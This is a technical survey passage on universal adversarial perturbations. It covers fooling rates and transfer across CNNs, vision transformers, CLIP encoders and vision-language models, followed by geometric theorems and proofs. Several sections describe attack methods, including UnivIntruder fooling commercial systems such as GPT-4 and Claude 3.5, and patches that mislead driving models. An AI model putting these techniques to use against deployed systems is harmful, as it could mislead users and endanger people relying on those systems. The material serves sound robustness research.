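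This relation helps when comparing papers. Shafahi and colleagues measured 36.0% accuracy for VGG-16 under a perturbation from the original algorithm. If that perturbation had matched the 2016 fooling rate of 78.3%, it would have had to turn about half of the network's mistakes into correct predictions, so it was almost certainly weaker than the 2016 perturbation.

The fooling rate also counts every changed label equally, whether the network relabels a hen as a "cock" or a "teapot". Because it is an average over all images, it doesn't show which classes are affected most. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues cites work showing that universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally.

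Some label changes may come from a defence rather than the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested DM-UAP against DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The average fooling rate was 39.7% for DM-UAP and 37.8% for plain batch gradient steps. With JPEG compression as the defence, the rates were further apart, at 80.1% and 67.7%. The small gap under DiffPure suggests that its cleaning changed some of the labels.

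### How few images are enough

Using only 500 images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. Those images could cover at most half of the 1,000 classes, so an effective perturbation does not require a sample from every class. The researchers attribute this to similarities between the decision boundaries near different images, which are discussed in the next section.

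Zhang and colleagues reran the original algorithm with 500 images and got a fooling rate of only 15.9% on GoogLeNet, though their reruns were weaker than the 2016 runs. Newer methods do much better with small samples, and DM-UAP reached 88.1% on the same network. Khrulkov and Oseledets passed 60% with 64 images, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Their method looks for the input direction that most changes the output of one of the network's hidden layers.

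The sample doesn't have to come from ImageNet either. According to the same survey, the fooling rate of DF-UAP, a 2020 attack, fell by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the network, when it used images of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset instead of ImageNet. On VGG-16 it still fooled 92.2% of images.

### Different perturbations and dominant labels

Reshuffling the sample produced perturbations for GoogLeNet that look alike but are nearly orthogonal, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Patterns can look alike and still be orthogonal, as when regular stripes are shifted sideways by a quarter of their period.

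Nearly orthogonal perturbations aren't necessarily unrelated. The normalised inner product of two random vectors with 150,528 entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.0026, so a value of 0.1 would be nearly forty times larger than expected by chance. Even so, a defender who learned to recognise and remove one perturbation would still face the others.

The perturbations vary much more than the labels they produce. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from class i to class j if the network labeled most perturbed images of class i as j. The graph split into separate clusters, and in each cluster most of the arrows pointed to a single label, which they call a dominant label. One cluster on their conference poster consists mostly of household objects, including pillow, refrigerator, wardrobe and window shade.

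The algorithm does not target a particular label, so the researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many starting points. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes another explanation, in which the perturbation's own features outweigh those of the photograph, so the network classifies the perturbation and treats the photograph as noise. For instance, a perturbation made to produce the label "sea lion" contains shapes that a person can recognise as a sea lion.

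Attacks with a chosen target support the second account, at least in part. Huang and colleagues, whose X-Transfer attack computes one perturbation from many CLIP models, made perturbations for ten target descriptions with an ℓ∞ limit of 12. They tested these on nine CLIP models that they had not used to compute the perturbations. On average, 57.2% of perturbed ImageNet images matched the chosen description better than any of the 1,000 class names. An attacker can therefore create a dominant label, although the size of the regions may still determine which labels dominate when the attacker doesn't choose a target.

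### Transfer between the 2016 networks

A perturbation computed for one network often fools others. The table below shows fooling rates on the validation set with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Each row gives the network for which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation, and each column gives the network they tested it on. The rows run from the highest to the lowest average fooling rate on the other five networks.

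| Computed for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 47.4% | 48.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% |
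| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 45.5% | 78.9% |

The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%. Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It also depended on which network in a pair the perturbation was computed for. VGG-16's perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 55.8% of images, but CaffeNet's fooled VGG-16 on only 39.9%.

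How well a network's perturbations transfer to other networks depends partly on the attack. In the 2016 results, perturbations computed on GoogLeNet transferred worst, with an average fooling rate of 42.9% on the other five networks. With Zhang and colleagues' DM-UAP attack, GoogLeNet's perturbations transferred best among the five networks tested, with an average of 69.1% on the other four.

All six networks in the 2016 table were CNNs trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the table cannot show how much of their similarity comes from the training data and how much from the architecture. Tests on newer models vary both.

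### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. When the attacker has access to the network's weights, transformers are almost as easy to fool as CNNs. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports success rates of around 90% for both. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports a modest gap for the attack it introduces, which fooled three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, on 92.5%, 83.5% and 85.6% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 95.4% and 96.4% for two ResNets.

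Transformers seemed robust partly because they were tested with weaker attacks. An earlier method, Cosine-UAP, fooled the largest DeiT on 69.3% of images, 16 points less than FG-UAP. On ResNet-50, the two methods differed by only one point.

Universal perturbations transfer less well between transformers and CNNs than among CNNs. Zhang and colleagues computed DM-UAP perturbations for four transformers, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10, and tested them on five CNNs. The average fooling rates were 54.6% for ViT-B, 53.1% for DeiT-S, 50.0% for ViT-L and 39.5% for DeiT-B. Perturbations computed on CNNs had average fooling rates of 56.0% to 69.1% on the other CNNs.

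The 2021 comparison found that transformers resisted perturbations from other networks significantly better than CNNs did. Replacing convolutions isn't enough to make a network resistant, however. Transferred perturbations fooled MLP-Mixer, which combines patches through ordinary fully connected layers, more than 95% of the time, whichever type of network they came from.

### CLIP encoders

CLIP models classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of written class names. The part that turns an image into a vector, the image encoder, may be a CNN or a transformer. Huang and colleagues computed a perturbation from a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, with an ℓ∞ limit of 12, and tested it on nine others. They measured success as the relative loss of accuracy:

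(clean accuracy − accuracy on perturbed images) / clean accuracy

On ImageNet, the average relative loss of accuracy was 63.4%. An encoder with 70% clean accuracy would fall to about 26%, so its fooling rate would be at least 44%. The gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues caused a relative loss of 68% on VGG-16, with a slightly smaller perturbation limit and full access to the network. A perturbation made without access to the CLIP encoders under test therefore did nearly as much damage as one made for a specific older CNN.

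Much of this success came from using many source models. The ImageNet loss was 31.2% with a single source encoder, 56.0% with a pool of 16, 62.8% with 32 and 63.4% with 64. Some of the tested encoders also closely resembled encoders in the pool. One was an EVA02-E model trained on LAION-2B, and the pool contained a variant of it trained on the same data. This similarity doesn't explain the whole result, because five of the nine tested encoders came from OpenAI, which trained them on its own collection of images and captions, and no encoder in the pool was trained on that collection.

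Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on transformer encoders, but those computed on transformers transferred to convolutional encoders. Their selection rule, which favours models that resist the current perturbation, chose mostly transformers.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used CLIP to attack ordinary classifiers. Their method, UnivIntruder, computes a perturbation with one transformer-based CLIP model and a set of images from which they had removed all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The goal was to make the classifiers label every image "hen". They compared it with CleanSheet, an earlier universal attack that uses several small CNNs trained on the target dataset. The share of ImageNet images labelled "hen" was:

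| Network family under attack | UnivIntruder | CleanSheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 77.2% | 63.0% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 65.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 24.7% |
| Swin (a type of transformer) | 40.8% | 27.6% |

CleanSheet's success rate fell sharply on transformers, which supports the finding that perturbations from CNNs transfer poorly to them. UnivIntruder did better on both transformer families, although Swin remained the hardest to fool. UnivIntruder's CLIP model was trained on captioned web images rather than ImageNet's labelled set, so shared training photographs cannot be the main reason for the attack's success.

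These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2016. Forcing one chosen label is harder than causing any wrong label, but UnivIntruder's default ℓ∞ limit is 32, more than three times the usual one. On a 224 × 224 image, a limit of 32 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to about 12,400, compared with 4,700 for Huang and colleagues' limit of 12 and 3,900 for the original limit of 10. On CIFAR-10's small images, lowering UnivIntruder's limit from 32 to 16 cut its success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

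A larger limit also makes the pattern easier to see. Ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness examined UnivIntruder's images. At a limit of 16, they judged 64.5% of the images to have no visible perturbation. At 32, they could usually see the pattern but called only 32.7% of the images abnormal.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which then writes a caption or answers a question. Huang and colleagues tested their perturbation on four such models without adapting it to them. The relative losses in score were:

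| Model | Image encoder | Captions (COCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 53.7% |

The losses are mostly smaller than for the CLIP encoders alone, and the encoder alone doesn't determine their size. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same encoder, yet OpenFlamingo's caption score fell almost twice as far. BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 also share an encoder, and their losses differ even more. The language model and the way it is connected to the encoder must also affect the size of the loss. Image size may matter too, since Huang and colleagues had to enlarge the perturbation by different amounts for BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4.

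Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on commercial services with an ℓ∞ limit of 16. They submitted 100 perturbed ImageNet images by hand, with "hen" as the target. Success rates reached 84% on image search engines and 80% on vision-language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced both. The search figure is less exact than a fooling rate because search engines return pictures rather than labels, so the researchers had to grade how closely the results resembled the target.

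Some attacks on vision-language models change both the image and the text. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) uses a universal perturbation for each. It reports a success rate of nearly 90% with full access to the model, and 72.5% on image retrieval when a perturbation pair made for the ALBEF model is used against a convolutional CLIP model. When Huang and colleagues applied this method's perturbations to images alone, the best version reduced image-retrieval scores by an average of 35.7% across their nine encoders. The two tests used different source and target models, so the missing text change may account for only part of the gap.

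*LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several images in one prompt, also with an ℓ∞ limit of 12. Using two universal perturbations on different images in the prompt worked much better than using one, but adding more helped only slightly. Raising the limit above 12 did not increase success significantly either.

### Visible patches are a separate case

An adversarial patch covers a small area of the image and can change the pixels there by any amount. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made BLIP, an image-captioning model, produce chosen captions 94–96% of the time by altering 7 of the 577 squares into which BLIP divides an image. The altered squares are plainly visible. Seven squares of 16 × 16 pixels contain 5,376 colour values. If each changes by 100, the ℓ2 norm is about 7,300, less than UnivIntruder's limit allows, but the ℓ∞ norm is ten times the 2016 limit.

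Patches can also transfer between systems. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards as a car approached. They report that patches transferred between three driving models manipulated the output in 64.7–79.4% of video frames, compared with 78.5–89.1% for patches tested on the model they were made for. They also report transfer rates of 73–91%, but these divide a patch's success on a new model by its success on the original one, so they aren't fooling rates.

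## First sufficient condition: flat boundaries facing similar directions

A fixed vector can move many images across a decision boundary if the boundaries near those images face similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found signs of this similarity in 2016 and based a theorem on it in 2017. The theorem works well for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it guarantees only vectors much longer than the universal perturbations their algorithm finds.

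### Normal vectors that share a subspace

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for images in the ImageNet validation set, scaled each one to length 1, and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖₂ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖₂ ]

Each column of N is the unit normal vector of the boundary near one image. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how widely the columns spread over different directions. The first singular vector is the direction along which the squared components of the normals have the largest sum, and σ₁² is that sum. The second singular vector is the direction with the largest such sum, σ₂², among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

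Because every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values always add up to n. The share

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / n

is therefore the average squared length of the unit normals after projection onto the first m singular vectors. If it is close to 1 for a small m, most normals lie close to an m-dimensional subspace.

For a two-class linear classifier, every normal is parallel to w, so σ₁² = n and all the other singular values are zero. If the normals were instead unrelated, like 50,000 random unit vectors in 150,000 dimensions, the singular values would lie between about 0.42 and 1.58, and the first 100 would account for at most 0.5% of the sum of squares. The researchers found that CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors. They concluded that most of the normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space, called the normal subspace,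 S_f.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his colleagues tested the idea by drawing a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used to compute the singular vectors, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the universal perturbation.

The normals share a subspace, but they don't all point the same way within it. Singular values can't show this, because a normal and its opposite contribute equally to them. The researchers also tried the sum of the sample images' minimal perturbations, but it fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation did at a comparable norm. This may be because opposing normals cancel in the sum.

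A shared subspace also helps explain why 500 sample images were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. Each step of the algorithm is roughly a normal vector, so with an ℓ2 budget v is roughly a combination of the sample images' normals. If most normals lie near a subspace of a few hundred dimensions, those of 500 images already span much of it, and v can have a substantial component along a new image's normal. That component would be almost zero if the normals were unrelated.

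*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) computes a universal direction in a similar way. Its attack, UAP-PCA, uses a closed formula based on the second-moment matrix of the gradients of a smoothed loss, which avoids a search over many passes. For unit normals, the corresponding matrix is NNᵀ/n, and its eigenvectors are the singular vectors of N.

### The flat model

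The 2017 theorem needs an assumption about the boundary near each image. The plane tangent to the boundary at x + r(x) consists of the points x + v for which r(x)·v = ‖r(x)‖₂². The flat model treats this plane as the edge of the image's region, so that the label changes once v goes beyond it. Since a universal direction may use either sign, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the assumption for v and −v together. For every v of length at most ρ,

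if |r(x)·v| ≥ ‖r(x)‖₂², then k(x + v) ≠ k(x) or k(x − v) ≠ k(x)

A vector v meets the condition on the left exactly when x + v lies outside a strip centred on x. The strip's edges are the tangent plane and its mirror image on the far side of x. There need not be a real boundary at the mirror image, because if v crosses that edge, −v crosses the tangent plane.

A boundary that bends towards the image also satisfies the model, because the label changes before v reaches the tangent plane. The model fails if the boundary bends away from the image, or if the label changes back further out. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) points out in the doctoral thesis *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* that the model does not restrict the scores away from the boundary. For example, if the difference between two class scores is (w·x + b)(1 + ‖x‖₂²), the scores are far from linear, but the decision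 boundary is exactly the hyperplane w·x + b = 0.

Linear classifiers satisfy the model at any distance ρ. For deep networks, the evidence is mostly visual. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted the boundaries of three networks in planes containing r(x) and a random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight, except where two of them met. The plot for VGG-F, an ImageNet network, extended sideways to at least 100 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

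These plots follow random directions, but the theorem uses vectors from a subspace that contains the normals, so the plots don't test the assumption where it matters most for the theorem. The thesis also shows planes in which the boundary curves sharply, and Moosavi Dezfooli warns that flat random cross-sections don't rule out directions in which it curves sharply.

### The flat-boundary theorem

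To simplify the statement, suppose that every image lies at distance 1 from the boundary, so ‖r(x)‖₂ = 1. All lengths are then multiples of the distance to the boundary. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. There is an m-dimensional subspace S such that ‖P_S r(x)‖₂ ≥ 1 − τ for almost all images x, where P_S r(x) is the projection of r(x) onto S.
2. The flat model holds for almost all images up to the distance ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − τ)), where e ≈ 2.718.

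Then there is a vector v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ such that

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) or k(x − v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

In other words, v is a universal direction for a share 1 − δ of images.

The slack τ, which the paper writes as ξ, is the amount by which a normal may fall short of lying in S. The normals lie exactly in S when τ = 0, but may make an angle of up to 60° with it when τ = 0.5, which only doubles the bound on v. Even this is a strong requirement in a large space, because a random unit vector in 150,528 dimensions typically has a projection of length about 0.026 onto a 100-dimensional subspace.

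The bound grows with √m, while the length of random noise that changes the label grows with √d. If m is much smaller than d, the theorem therefore guarantees a universal perturbation much shorter than such noise.

Without further assumptions, no theorem could replace √m with something that grows more slowly. Suppose the images fall into m equal groups, each with a flat boundary at distance 1, and the groups' normals are mutually perpendicular. To work on a group, v needs a component of at least 1 along that group's normal, in either direction. To work on a share 1 − δ of the groups, v must therefore have length at least √((1 − δ)m).

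### The proof

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove the theorem by drawing v at random from S and showing that it does well enough on average.

1. **Draw a random vector.** Let v = ρu, where u is a unit vector in S and every direction is equally likely. Let G(v) be the share of images on which v or −v changes the label. The aim is to show that G(v) averages at least 1 − δ.

2. **Swap the averages.** Picture a table with a row for each vector and a column for each image, with a 1 where the vector works and a 0 where it doesn't. G(v) is the average of a row. The average of all the row averages equals the average of all the column averages. It is therefore enough to show that, for almost every image taken separately, a random v works with probability at least 1 − δ.

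3. **Apply the flat model.** Since ‖r(x)‖₂ = 1, v works on x whenever |r(x)·v| ≥ 1.

4. **Project onto S.** Because v lies in S, the part of r(x) perpendicular to S adds nothing to r(x)·v. Let n be the unit vector along P_S r(x). Then

   |r(x)·v| = ρ ‖P_S r(x)‖₂ |n·u| ≥ ρ(1 − τ) |n·u|

   So v works whenever |n·u| ≥ 1/(ρ(1 − τ)), which equals δ/√(em).

5. **Bound the chance of a small inner product.** A unit vector drawn at random in m dimensions usually has a component of about 1/√m along n. A component much smaller than that is unlikely. For any β between 0 and 1, a standard lemma, which Fawzi and colleagues also use, gives

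   P( (n·u)² ≤ β/m ) ≤ √β · e^((1 − β)/2)

Setting β = δ²/e makes the right-hand side at most (δ/√e) · √e = δ. The chance that |n·u| falls below δ/√(em) is therefore at most δ.

6. **Pick a vector.** A random v works on almost every image with probability at least 1 − δ, so G(v) averages at least 1 − δ. The values of G(v) can't all lie below their own average, so at least one v satisfies G(v) ≥ 1 − δ.

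In two dimensions, we can calculate the chance of failure directly. Suppose m = 2, τ = 0 and v has length 3.24. This vector misses an image if it lies within 18° of being perpendicular to the image's normal, because 3.24 × sin 18° ≈ 1. The directions that miss form two arcs of 36° each, so a random v has a 72/360 = 20% chance of missing any given image. If the normals are spread evenly around the circle, every v of this length misses 20% of the images, but if they cluster, some vectors miss fewer. The theorem's bound for m = 2 and δ = 0.2 is 11.7, more than three times the length needed.

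The proof also shows that universal directions are common in S. A random v misses at most a share δ of images on average, so at most half of the draws can miss more than 2δ. With δ = 0.1, at least half of random draws from S are universal directions for 80% of images or more. The experiment with the first 100 singular vectors is therefore a natural test of the idea, although it came before the theorem.

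The result assumes that every image lies at distance 1, but the researchers say it extends easily to varying distances. One way is to choose a distance D that only a small share η of images exceed, multiply v by D, and count the images beyond D as failures. The guarantee then drops from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − η. A small share of images whose normals lie far from S, or whose boundaries don't fit the flat model, can be counted as failures in the same way.

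The proof of the curved-boundary theorem uses the same averaging argument. It differs only in how it bounds the chance that a random vector fails on a single image.

### What the bound gives for linear classifiers

A linear classifier with L classes gives class i the score wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The boundary between classes i and j is a hyperplane with normal vector wᵢ − wⱼ. Each normal is a linear combination of the L − 1 vectors w₂ − w₁, …, w_L − w₁, so all the normals lie in a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions. The theorem therefore applies with m = L − 1 and τ = 0.

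With δ = 0.2, the bound is √e/0.2 ≈ 8.2 times √m. For classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images and of 224 × 224 ImageNet images, it gives:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Dimensions containing the normals, m | 9 | 999 |
| Dimensions of the image space, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Bound on the universal direction | 25 | 261 |
| Usual scale for random noise, √d | 55 | 388 |
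| The theorem's bound with m = d | 457 | 3,198 |

Lengths are multiples of the distance to the boundary. Comparing 25 with 55, or 261 with 388, understates the advantage of the universal direction, because √d leaves out the factor of 8.2. The last row includes that factor by taking S to be the whole image space, which makes v random noise. When both bounds include it, restricting v to the normals' subspace makes the bound √(d/m) times shorter, which is about 18 times for CIFAR-10 and 12 times for ImageNet.

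The bounds are also higher than necessary. Calculating the probability in step 5 exactly, instead of using the lemma, lowers them to about 11 for ten classes and 125 for 1,000. Part of the remaining excess comes from drawing v at random. With two classes, m = 1 and the theorem gives a bound of 8.2, but a vector of length 1 along w works on every image.

### What the theorem says about a single sign

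The theorem guarantees only a universal direction, meaning that for at least a share 1 − δ of images, either v or −v changes the predicted label. The better of the two signs is therefore guaranteed to work on only (1 − δ)/2 of images, or 40% when δ = 0.2. A longer v allows a smaller δ, but the guarantee for a single sign never exceeds 50%.

No single perturbation can fool a balanced two-class linear classifier on more than 50% of images. With more classes, the 50% figure arises because the proof considers only the boundary nearest to each image. Adding v to any image changes the score of class j by wⱼ·v. If v raises one class's score more than any other's, a long enough v gives every image that class's label. With ten equally common classes, this fools the classifier on 90% of images. Universal perturbations for GoogLeNet similarly push many images toward a few dominant labels. Flat boundaries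 can therefore allow universal perturbations that fool most images, but the theorem doesn't show how short these can be.

### Why the theorem falls short for deep networks

If a typical minimal perturbation for CaffeNet has a norm of about 52, a universal perturbation of norm 2,000 is about 39 times as long. For a linear classifier with the same 1,000 classes, the bound on this ratio is 261, which corresponds to a norm of about 13,400. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals to deep networks' decision boundaries typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which raises the bound further. They conclude that the flat model cannot fully explain how vulnerable these networks are.

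The theorem is far from guaranteeing a universal direction of length 39 for 80% of images. For that, the normals would have to lie in a subspace of at most 22 dimensions, or just under 100 with the exact probability in step 5. Even then, the guarantee for a single sign would cover only 40% of images, less than half the fooling rate that the algorithm achieved.

Moosavi-Dezfooli's second argument in the thesis rests on a gap in fooling rates. A random vector from the normal subspace fooled 38% of images, while the algorithm's perturbation fooled 85%, and he takes this as proof that the flat model falls short. But the 2016 paper attributes the gap to the algorithm choosing its direction to fool as many images as possible, which a random draw does not do.

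The earlier explanation weakens the later argument, because a perfectly flat classifier could show a similar gap. Suppose that all the normals lay in the span of the first 100 singular vectors and that every image were at a distance of 52 from a flat boundary. A random vector of norm 2,000 from that subspace would typically have a component of about 200 along each normal, pointing towards the boundary half the time. It would cross the nearest boundary for about 40% of images, close to the 38% measured, and a well-chosen vector could cross it for more.

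The close match is partly luck. On the same assumptions, a random vector from the whole space would have a component of only about 5 along each normal and would fool almost no images. The researchers found that such vectors fooled 10% of images. Some images must therefore lie much closer to the boundary than 52, and some of the normals probably lie partly outside the 100-dimensional subspace.

The theorem's assumptions are also difficult to check on a trained network, because they depend on r(x), which DeepFool and similar methods only approximate. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) uses a related condition on the classifier's gradients, which are easier to measure.

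Comparing random vectors with other random vectors is a fairer test of the flat model, because it removes the algorithm's advantage of choosing its direction. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, random vectors from a subspace chosen for the boundary's curvature fooled a small network more often than random vectors from the normal subspace.

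## Second sufficient condition: boundaries that curve in shared directions

A step parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but if the boundary bends towards the image, a sideways step reaches it, and so does a step of the same length in the opposite direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues based their second theorem on this fact. The theorem guarantees a universal perturbation, not just a universal direction, if the boundaries near most images bend towards them along the same directions.

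### Measuring curvature

The curvature of a plane curve at a point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. A straight line has curvature 0. The boundary's curvature is positive if the circle's centre is on the same side of the boundary as the image, so that the boundary bends towards the image, and negative if the boundary bends away.

A decision boundary in d dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions, so its curvature at a point is usually measured within a planar slice. Let z = x + r(x) be the boundary point nearest to the image x, and take the plane through x spanned by r(x) and v. This plane cuts the boundary in a curve through z, called a normal section because the plane contains the boundary's normal vector at z.

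The curvature of this slice comes from the second derivatives of the classifier's scores. Let j be the image's label, i the label on the other side of the boundary, and F = fᵢ − fⱼ the gap between their scores. F is negative at x, zero on the boundary and positive just beyond it. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of F at z. For a unit vector t, tᵀHt is the second derivative of F along t, which measures how quickly the slope of F changes in that direction.

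Now let t be tangent to the boundary. Let s be the distance moved from z along t, and n the distance moved outwards along r(x). Close to z,

F ≈ ‖∇F(z)‖₂ n + ½ (tᵀHt) s²

The boundary is where F = 0, so it follows the curve n = −½ s² (tᵀHt) / ‖∇F(z)‖₂. A circle of radius R that touches z with its centre on the image's side follows n ≈ −s²/(2R). Matching the two gives

1/R = tᵀHt / ‖∇F(z)‖₂

The curvatures along d − 1 mutually perpendicular tangent directions describe all the bending at z. These directions, called principal directions, are eigenvectors of PHP, where P is the projection onto the tangent plane, and the curvatures along them are the principal curvatures. The curvature along any other tangent direction is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by the squares of the direction's components. For example, if a straight trough has curvature 0.2 across and 0 lengthwise, its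 curvature along the diagonal is 0.1.

Because of this averaging, a boundary can look flat in random slices and still bend sharply in some directions. Suppose 50 of the 150,527 principal curvatures at a point are 0.1 and the rest are zero. The curvature along a random tangent direction then averages 0.1 × 50/150,527, or about 0.00003.

### Why a sideways step reaches a curved boundary

As in the previous section, let the distance from the image to the boundary be 1. Suppose that, in the plane of r(x) and v, the points that keep the image's label form a disc of radius 5. The image is then 4 from the centre, so by Pythagoras a step perpendicular to r(x) leaves the disc once its length exceeds √(5² − 4²) = 3.

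More generally, a step at an angle θ to r(x) leaves the disc when its length ρ satisfies ρ² + 8ρ cos θ − 9 = 0. The next table compares this length with the lengths needed to cross a flat boundary and a circular boundary of radius 5 that bends away from the image.

| Angle to r(x) | Bends towards the image | Flat | Bends away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
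| 60° | 1.61 | 2.00 | never |
| 90° | 3.00 | never | never |
| 120° | 5.61 | never | never |
| 180° | 9.00 | never | never |

Curvature hardly matters for steps that point nearly straight at the boundary. In the thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli shows that for gently curved boundaries, the relative effect of curvature on step length is at most a constant times tan²θ / R. This bound grows without limit as θ, the angle between the step and r(x), approaches 90°. In a high-dimensional space, a fixed vector is usually nearly perpendicular to r(x), the direction in which curvature matters most.

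*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) gives a short version of the argument for universal perturbations. Positive curvature near an image puts an upper limit on the distance to the boundary in that direction. If many images share the direction and the limit, one vector can move all of them across the boundary, and a shorter vector is enough when the curvature is higher.

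### The quadratic model

To turn this into a theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the tangent plane of the flat model with a quadratic surface. Write r for r(x). The model holds up to a distance ρ if, for every v of length at most ρ,

if (v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + α r·(v − r) ≥ 0, then k(x + v) ≠ k(x)

where α = ‖∇F(z)‖₂ / ‖r‖₂. This version corrects an inequality sign in the published condition but keeps its missing factor of ½. Both are discussed below.

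The second term measures how far x + v lies beyond the tangent plane at z, and the first adds the effect of curvature. When H = 0, the condition reduces to r·v ≥ ‖r‖₂², which is the flat model for a single sign. When the curvature is positive, the first term can make the sum positive even if x + v does not reach the tangent plane.

F compares only classes i and j, but once class i scores higher than class j, the label can no longer be j, whatever the other classes score. The model requires the label to change outside the quadratic surface, but the label may also change inside it.

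### The curved-boundary theorem

Assume again that ‖r(x)‖₂ = 1 for every image. Choose κ > 0, δ > 0 and an m-dimensional subspace S, and let

ρ = √(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

where log is the natural logarithm. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The quadratic model holds up to the distance ρ for almost all images.
2. For almost every image x, a vector v drawn at random from S has a probability of at least 1 − β of satisfying uᵀHu / α ≥ κ‖u‖₂² for every vector u in the plane spanned by r(x) and v.

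Then there is a vector v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ such that

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ − β

The subspace S must be the same for all images, but the share β of directions that fail the second assumption can differ from one image to the next. S can also be a very small part of the image space. The theorem requires curvature along most directions of S and puts no condition on the curvature elsewhere.

Since lengths are measured in multiples of the distance to the boundary, κ depends on that distance as well as on the boundary's shape. If the same boundary were ten times farther from the image, κ would be ten times larger.

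### The proof

Steps 2 to 6 replace the flat case's estimate for a single image.

1. **Draw a random vector.** Let v = ρs, where s is a random unit vector in S. By the averaging argument of the previous section, it is enough to show that, for almost every image, v changes the label with probability at least 1 − δ − β.

2. **Apply the quadratic model.** Dividing by α shows that v works whenever

   (v − r)ᵀH(v − r)/α + r·(v − r) ≥ 0

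3. **Replace the Hessian with κ.** The vector v − r lies in the plane of r and v. By the second assumption, the first term is therefore at least κ‖v − r‖₂², except with probability β. Outside this exception, v works whenever

   κ‖v − r‖₂² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0

   Completing the square shows that this holds everywhere except inside a disc of radius 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at z.

4. **Expand.** With ‖r‖₂ = ‖s‖₂ = 1 and v = ρs, the condition becomes

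   κρ² + κ − 1 + ρ(1 − 2κ)(s·r) ≥ 0

   Only the last term is random. It can be negative, for instance when v points away from the boundary.

5. **Bound the random term.** A random unit vector in m dimensions rarely has a large component along any fixed direction. The standard estimate is

   P( s·r ≤ −t ) ≤ 2 exp(−mt²/2)

With C = √(2 log(2/δ)) and t = C/√m, the right-hand side equals δ. If r lies partly outside S, only its projection onto S contributes to s·r, which tends to be even smaller.

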